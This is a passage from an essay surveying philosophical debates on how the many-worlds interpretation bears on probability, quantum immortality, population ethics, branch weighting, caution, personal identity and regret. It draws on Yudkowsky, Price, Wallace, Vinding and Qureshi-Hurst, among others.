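In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes widen Adlam's earlier attack, arguing that no route to the Born rule can work. They argue that believers in many worlds can't simply add the rule to the basic laws, because branches aren't among the basic things those laws describe. Believers can't learn it from past experience, because nearly every pattern of experience, regular or not, occurs in some branch. And they can't deduce it from symmetry, because symmetries support probabilities only when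 some process selects an outcome. A round dartboard looks the same however you turn it, but that helps you predict where a dart will land only if you know something about how people throw. Many worlds has no process like the throw to select one outcome.

The dartboard is a good objection to using symmetry to work out what you will see, but it is weaker against Greaves. A parent can treat two children alike without imagining a lottery that picks one of them, so a person could also care equally about two equally weighted successors. Adlam and Barandes have another argument that does apply to her view. If a sceptic asks why it is rational to care by weight, the natural answer is that people who do so will probably fare better, but "probably" already assumes that weights are probabilities. There are always some successors who break the rule and prosper. Greaves can only reply that caring by weight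 has no further justification, just as self-interest has none.

The philosopher David Papineau thinks believers in a single world face the same problem. They also say that we should act on objective probabilities, and he finds no agreed justification for that either. Price disagrees. He holds that a probability is by definition a guide for people who don't know what will happen, so using it as one needs no further justification. A branch weight is a physical quantity, and somebody has to show that it can guide choices in the same way.

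*Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin 2026) describes probability in many worlds as still "strongly contested", and says it is unclear whether the many proposed solutions support or undermine one another. It also reports a worry that the Deutsch-Wallace argument is circular. Decoherence never removes interference completely, so physicists must neglect the remainder before they can speak of separate branches, and the usual reason for neglecting something with a tiny weight is that it is improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia, revised in June, calls the recent literature on the argument mostly critical. Some defenders of many worlds are dissatisfied too. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (Ridley 2025) finds the existing accounts inadequate and proposes a new foundation that treats past and future symmetrically. Wallace, however, holds that if quantum mechanics is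 correct, branch weights are the objective probabilities that science needs, or at least determine them.

Yudkowsky's advice only requires branch weights to be a reasonable guide to choice, so it doesn't depend on a proof that they must guide it. Nobody has produced a workable alternative. Branch counting gives no definite numbers, and Price admits that his scattered principles don't add up to a policy. Someone who was content to act on probabilities before learning about many worlds can reasonably act on weights afterwards, though nobody has yet shown that refusing to do so is a mistake.

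### Quantum immortality

Suppose a patient survives an illness in branches with a total weight of 0.1. The ordinary rule gives a 10% chance of survival. Believers in quantum immortality say the patient should expect to live, because the patient will experience nothing in the other branches. In effect, they drop the branches where the patient dies and scale up the weights of the rest until they add to 1.

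Yudkowsky has said he suspects that the idea will not "work out". Jeff Kaufman replies that branches without you still count. Parents want their children to be safe even after the parents die, and if a patient dies in branches with nine-tenths of the weight, the patient's children will grieve in those branches. Price's remark about the dying makes the more general point that people's choices can concern futures they won't experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone who cares about branches in proportion to their weight should treat a danger as seriously as they would in a single world. So even if the idea were true, it would be no reason to risk one's life.

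In a lecture published in 2004, the philosopher David Lewis argued that people who should always expect to survive should mostly expect to survive in poor condition. Branches where they narrowly escape with lasting injuries carry far more weight than branches where they escape unharmed. The injuries accumulate over time, so in the future he describes they decline endlessly without dying.

Carroll, Papineau and Wallace all reject quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* grants that this position is tenable but argues that it is harder for them to hold than they think. The argument is directed at a spare version of many worlds that accepts very little beyond the quantum state, with no deep facts about personal identity and no values beyond the physical ones.

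One of the alleged drawbacks concerns whether people who have survived something very unlikely thereby have evidence for many worlds. Papineau says they don't. He argues that many worlds guarantees a survivor, but I have learned something more specific, that the survivor is me, and many worlds doesn't make that any likelier. According to the paper, this reasoning would also rule out a popular explanation of why the constants of physics suit life, that there are many universes and we could only find ourselves in a suitable one. All three men have shown some sympathy for that explanation. The reasoning also seems to need a deep fact about identity. If a person is only a chain of connected stages, then once the danger has passed "I" can refer only to the survivor, so "the survivor is me" tells me nothing new.

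According to the paper, the opponents have three options for the case of a person looking ahead to a danger. They can accept deep facts about identity, accept objective facts about what is valuable, or admit that there is no fact about whether the person should expect to survive.

The last option looks acceptable. The paper deals only with idealized cases in which death follows the branching instantly, before anyone can notice, and illnesses and accidents are rarely like that. More importantly, people can care what happens in the branches where they die even if there is no objective fact about what to expect. It is enough that they care about their children, their unfinished work or the years they would lose, as nearly everyone did before hearing of many worlds.

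## Arguments that branching changes what is right or how to feel

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions to his own advice, one of which concerns how many people there should be. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, prefer a hundred people with a welfare of 2 each to ten people with 8 each, because the totals are 200 and 80. Average utilitarians prefer the ten people. Yudkowsky wrote that average utilitarianism "suddenly looks a lot more attractive" if many worlds is true. He reasoned that other branches already contain plenty of people of every kind, so we needn't create as many as possible here and can concentrate on the average quality of life in the future branches we are responsible for.

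The other exception is about discovery. Yudkowsky told readers to enjoy finding out anything they didn't already know, because someone in another branch already knows everything there is to know and it is meaningless to call anybody the first. This advice doesn't depend much on many worlds, since a student who works out an old theorem alone can enjoy it in a single world too. "First" also still has a clear meaning within a branch. If a scientist in another branch has found a vaccine, patients here still have to wait until someone here finds it.

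### More people or happier people

Readers mostly argued about the first exception. One asked whether Yudkowsky would kill everyone except the happiest person in order to raise the average. He said no, because deaths are very bad in themselves and killing people means more of them have short lives. Another suspected that he had always preferred the average view and was using many worlds to justify it. Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he remembered, he had adopted the average view as a direct result of believing in a "Big World", a universe that is large compared with the number of different things it could contain.

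A third reader reversed the argument, asking why we shouldn't instead treat the average quality of life as fixed across all the branches, stop worrying about it, and create as many people as we like. Yudkowsky replied that this broke Egan's law. Nobody in a single world thinks of the quality of life as fixed, and people's choices affect it just as much if there are many worlds.

That is a good reply, but it also counts against his own exception. Nobody in a single world thinks of the number of people as fixed either, and having a child still adds a person to this branch. The exception also fits badly with the "generalized past". Yudkowsky tells readers to treat branches outside their future like the twelfth century, yet he says the people in those branches make creating new people here less important. He could say that Egan's law covers only observations and everyday choices, but then he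 couldn't use it against the third reader.

That December, he gave a fuller argument in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. Following the physicist Max Tegmark, he listed three separate reasons to believe in a Big World: space may be infinite, new universes may constantly bud off from old ones, and quantum states branch. If everyone is born somewhere, deciding not to create a person here doesn't deprive that person of existence. It only means more of their lives begin in places with a higher standard of living.

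Yudkowsky imagined a universe with 999 happy babies for every unhappy one, and asked whether the happy regions should produce ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. Suppose each happy baby has a welfare of 10 and the unhappy one has −10. The total is 9,980 and the average is 9.98. After the change, 9,990 babies have a welfare of 1 and one has −10. The total is still 9,980, so a total utilitarian would be indifferent, but the average drops to about 1. Yudkowsky thought the happy regions shouldn't make the change, but he wasn't sure his argument made sense. He called himself "stupid with respect to anthropics", the study of what people can infer from their own existence as observers.

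He pictured a survey with an "exists" box ticked for every possible baby. A commenter objected that if every box is already ticked, and only the ticks matter, then nothing we do matters. The commenter suggested replacing the ticks with dials that show how much each person exists. Yudkowsky said he called this quantity "reality-fluid" to remind himself how confused he was about it.

The idea that our choices affect how much of each possible life exists across the branches explains why improving lives is worthwhile. But it weakens the case for fewer births, because having a child here means more of that child's life exists. To keep his conclusion, Yudkowsky has to say that the proportion of good lives matters and the total amount doesn't. He takes this view of his own future, since he doesn't feel better off for constantly splitting and wants the largest possible share of his future selves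 to be happy. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from physics.

Another commenter imagined a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth instantly and painlessly, and asked why people in other branches would make births here less important but not these deaths. Yudkowsky can say that death is bad in itself, but the commenter argued that someone else can just as easily say that new lives are good in themselves.

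### Whether later events matter more

If the number of people multiplies every second, a total utilitarian who counts branches should think almost everything of value lies in the future. Kaufman (2012), in *Many-worlds implies the future matters more*, imagined choosing whether to eat some chocolate in one hour or in two, when vastly more copies of him would exist to enjoy it. He concluded that donors should give less to mosquito nets, which mainly help people now, and more to things like preventing human extinction.

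He withdrew the argument the same day, after a comment by Mitchell Porter. Porter, who did not endorse many worlds, pointed out that when a branch divides, its weight divides too. He added that quantum mechanics predicts only relative frequencies, such as one result occurring twice as often as another. It doesn't predict whether an even split produces two worlds or two billion. Anyone who counts worlds therefore gives enormous moral importance to a number that no experiment could reveal.

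The LessWrong essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* makes a similar argument at greater length. Suppose every world splits into ten each day, and you can book either five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time. The visit has no lasting effects, not even a fond memory. In ten days there will be 10¹⁰ copies of you, so the choice is between

$$1 \times 5 = 5 \text{ hours} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{10} \times 2 = 20 \text{ billion hours}$$

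By the same reasoning, an hour in the dentist's chair today is far better than half an hour in ten days. But if each future copy has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, the later spa visit is worth

$$10^{10} \times 10^{-10} \times 2 = 2 \text{ hours}$$

and you should go today, as anyone would have said to begin with.

Without weights, it is hard to see when you should ever go. Half an hour tomorrow would be as good as five hours today, and so would three minutes the day after or eighteen seconds the day after that. As long as the spa kept offering more time than this, you would keep postponing. One of Kaufman's commenters asked at what point anybody would eat the chocolate. Someone correctly replied that a wine that keeps improving raises the same puzzle without branching, although real wine improves much more slowly than tenfold a day.

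A commenter on the spa example explained mathematically what is wrong with counting branches. A quantum state can be written as a list of amplitudes, one for each possible branch. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) has one branch, while (1, *x*, *x*, *x*), where *x* is tiny but not zero, has four. If *x* is 0.001, the three new branches have a combined weight of about three in a million. So an immeasurably small change in the state can quadruple the count while hardly affecting the weights, and nobody could ever know the state precisely enough to count.

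Vinding (2018), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, rejects the idea of a growing future for another reason. Drawing on Tegmark, he compares the worlds to a rope instead of a branching tree. The worlds all existed from the start, exactly alike, and they gradually diverge. On this picture, ten billion identical people already exist on the day you choose, and a spa visit today gives each of them five hours.

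*Ethics in Many Worlds* challenges this reply on the grounds that a mind may be a pattern of computation. If every wire in a conscious machine were split lengthwise to make two working machines, there would seem to be two minds, but it would be odd to say that both were in the original machine. If identical copies are a single mind until they diverge, branching does increase the number of minds. Vinding's rope analogy therefore depends on an unsettled question about minds, as well as on cosmology.

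The essay also suggests that even a slight belief in many worlds should change our plans. A one-in-a-million chance that the ten billion copies count separately would still make the later visit worth 20,000 hours. The essay compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, since anybody could control our plans by inventing a theory with even more copies.

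### Suffering in low-weight branches

Weights give a sensible answer about the spa, but it is unclear whether they should apply to people. Nobody can feel the weight of their branch, and *Ethics in Many Worlds* holds that an experience matters because of what it feels like. It also asks whether weighting implies that your welfare matters far less today than it did yesterday, since your present branch is only a small part of yesterday's.

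To answer the second worry, suppose your branch divides into ten equal branches overnight. A headache in all ten tomorrow counts for exactly as much as one headache today. Within any one of the ten, the benefits and drawbacks of every option count for a tenth as much as before, so the options rank the same. One of Yudkowsky's readers still found this discouraging, because effort feels as hard as ever while the benefits keep shrinking. But the effort is in the same branch as the benefits, so it counts for less too.

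The first worry is harder to answer. In a LessWrong discussion from November 2024, a commenter compared a branch's weight with distance. Many utilitarians think that a life on the other side of the world is worth as much as a life next door, because distance doesn't affect what the life is like for the person living it. It is unclear why weight should be different. Discounting lives in low-weight branches would make sense if the people there were barely conscious, but we have no reason to think they are, and our own branch probably has a tiny weight too.

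Another commenter answered that two people count for more than one, and that saving someone for certain is better than a 50% chance of doing so. The objector replied that a branch's weight is neither a number of people nor a chance, since every outcome occurs under many-worlds, and that treating it as either assumes the conclusion.

A defender of weights in the discussion of *Ethics in Many Worlds* had a better answer, which is that weight tells us how to count experiences and isn't a property of them. Utilitarians already multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, and this doesn't imply that a lone sufferer feels less pain. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) puts a similar idea into a formula:

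$$U = \sum_i \sum_p m_{ip}\, q_{ip}$$

Here *q* is the quality of life of person *p* in branch *i*, and *m* measures how much of that person's consciousness is in the branch. Someone who uses branch weight would make *m* proportional to it.

The defender of this way of counting argues that we need some limit on which minds to include. With a complicated enough code, the molecules in a mug of coffee could be said to represent 10²³ conscious experiences. Every state of the universe would then contain infinitely many copies of every experience, and we could not compare outcomes. This shows that we need some measure, but not that it has to be branch weight. The defender adds that we already use branch weights to predict what we will see and to make selfish choices, so it would be strange to use a different scale for other people.

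Price would not accept this. He asks why our concern for someone should depend on how much of them exists rather than simply on whether they are real. He also describes an alternative without weights, in which every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on us and we don't compare the claims numerically.

This proposal would do very little for the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an operation raises the weight of the branches where a patient recovers from 0.1 to 0.9. The patient recovers in some branches and suffers in others whether or not the surgeons operate, so someone who looks only at which outcomes occur has no reason to prefer the operation. Pruss concludes more generally that if total reality is the same whatever we do, no act relieves any suffering, and the part of ethics that deals with consequences is lost. Weights let us say what the surgeons achieve, and no rival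 view in these discussions explains why anyone should operate. This is a practical reason to use weights, but it doesn't prove that a patient in a low-weight branch matters less.

Weighting branches has its own problems when the stakes are extreme. *One world versus many* (2009) describes a bet that brings small gains in branches with nearly all the weight, but also creates a branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ and value −10³⁰. That branch contributes −100,000 to the weighted sum, which outweighs all the gains. In other cases the sum has no finite value. If there are branches of weight 2⁻ⁿ and value −3ⁿ for every large whole number *n*, each contributes −1.5ⁿ, and the total loss grows without limit.

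Ordinary expected value has the same problem with tiny probabilities. But as with the unlikely victims Price discusses, a believer in many worlds can't ignore the extreme branch on the grounds that it won't happen.

### Extreme caution

If every risk has real victims, perhaps we should take far fewer risks. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Vinding quotes, thinks people should drive "ultracautiously" to minimize the number of branches in which they injure anyone. He accepts that some harm is unavoidable, and says quantum mechanics would be false if a motorist didn't cause harm in a small share of branches.

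Vinding replies that reducing suffering and minimizing the branches in which you injure someone are different aims, because caution can do harm too. For example, a doctor who drives to a patient at a crawl might reduce the weight of the branches where she kills a pedestrian by one in ten million, but increase the weight of those where the patient dies by one in a million because she arrives late. Weighted by branch, crawling causes ten times as many deaths as it prevents. She should drive normally, just as she should if those figures were ordinary probabilities in a single world.

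Vinding also points out that an infinite or extremely large universe would already contain copies of every motorist, some of whom have accidents. People who believe in such a universe don't usually drive more slowly because of it, and he sees no reason why quantum copies should make a difference.

These replies succeed against Pearce's rule, though Vinding agrees that people may well need to be more careful than they are. Many drivers treat a small risk to strangers as no risk, and picturing somebody who really gets hurt may help them. Yudkowsky likewise thought that picturing nine worlds out of ten could help people who are bad at handling probabilities. A driver who becomes more careful for this reason is correcting something that would be a mistake even if there were only one world.

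### Identity and responsibility

The philosopher of religion Emily Qureshi-Hurst thinks that many worlds threatens blame and punishment. In her example, a granddaughter knocks over her grandmother at a birthday party. We should blame the granddaughter if she pushed her grandmother in a rage over the last piece of cake, but not if she slipped on a banana skin. Qureshi-Hurst explains in *Many worlds, many selves* that when we blame the granddaughter, we assume that she is the same person who did the pushing and that she did it freely.

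Branching challenges the first assumption. Suppose Alice splits into two people, Lefty and Righty. Both remember being Alice, but they have separate bodies and thoughts, so they are not identical to each other. Alice therefore cannot be identical to both, and some philosophers conclude that she no longer exists. In *The Many Worries of Many Worlds* (2023), Qureshi-Hurst cites Carroll's estimate that about 5,000 atoms decay in a human body every second. If each decay splits the world in two, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ new branches a second. A person who stops existing at each split would not exist long enough to be punished for anything.

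She discusses several possible solutions. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that strict identity isn't what matters, and that having two successors is about as good as ordinary survival. On another view, which she finds the most plausible, a person is a momentary stage linked to earlier stages, so two people who have branched apart can share a past without being identical.

Either view seems enough to keep ordinary responsibility. The woman in court remembers pushing her grandmother, still has the temper that led her to do it, and developed from the person who did it. An identical twin meets none of these conditions. A court also deals with only one of the culprit's successors, because the others are in different branches. Qureshi-Hurst's worry about freedom is that every branch is inevitable. This is the general problem of determinism, which Yudkowsky addressed in "Timeless Control".

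### Regret and consolation

The first post in the LessWrong series on the ethics of many worlds, from November 2024, accepts that branch weights leave decisions unchanged. But it argues that Yudkowsky and Wallace went too far in concluding that nothing else changes, because ethics is also about character and how to think and feel. A person who has to choose between two good options may feel less regret if another self gets to enjoy the one they gave up. Someone who has cancer or has been in a car crash may take comfort in the many branches where they are well. The post compares this to the calm that Stoic philosophers sought by taking a wider view of their troubles.

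A commenter objected that if many worlds doesn't change decisions, it shouldn't change our judgements of character either. That doesn't follow, because feelings, unlike decisions, often don't depend on what we can affect. If you learned that a friend you thought had drowned was living happily on an island nobody can ever reach, the news would be good even though you couldn't act on it.

The same reasoning should also make lucky people sad about their unlucky selves. This is less of a problem if the feelings are in proportion to each branch's weight. If a crash happens in branches with 1% of the weight, the injured driver can be glad about the other 99%, while the uninjured drivers have only 1% to be sad about. The comfort is greatest for rare misfortunes, and there is almost none for ageing, which happens in nearly every branch where a person survives.

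The idea about regret depends on decisions differing between branches, because otherwise no other self enjoys the rejected option. A quantum coin could make them differ. In *Many worlds, many selves*, Qureshi-Hurst describes a phone app that measures a photon and so lets its user live out both options, each in a different branch. She had been wondering whether to leave Oxford for a job hundreds of miles away. But if one option is better, tossing the coin is worse than choosing that option. If the job is worth 10 to her and staying is worth 8, choosing the job gives 10, while tossing an even coin gives 9 on average. The coin does as well as choosing only when the options are equally good, and in that case an ordinary coin would do as well too.

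Qureshi-Hurst turned the job down and likes to think that another Emily accepted it. She had taken the opposite view in the 2023 paper. Before an interview for her dream job, she told herself, partly as a joke, that she would get it in at least one world. But she decided that this would be no comfort if she was the one who didn't get it, because the successful candidate would not feel like her and they would never meet. We can't use physics to decide which reaction is right. People similarly differ in how they feel when a sister they have lost touch with does well. Some are glad, and others feel nothing or are envious.
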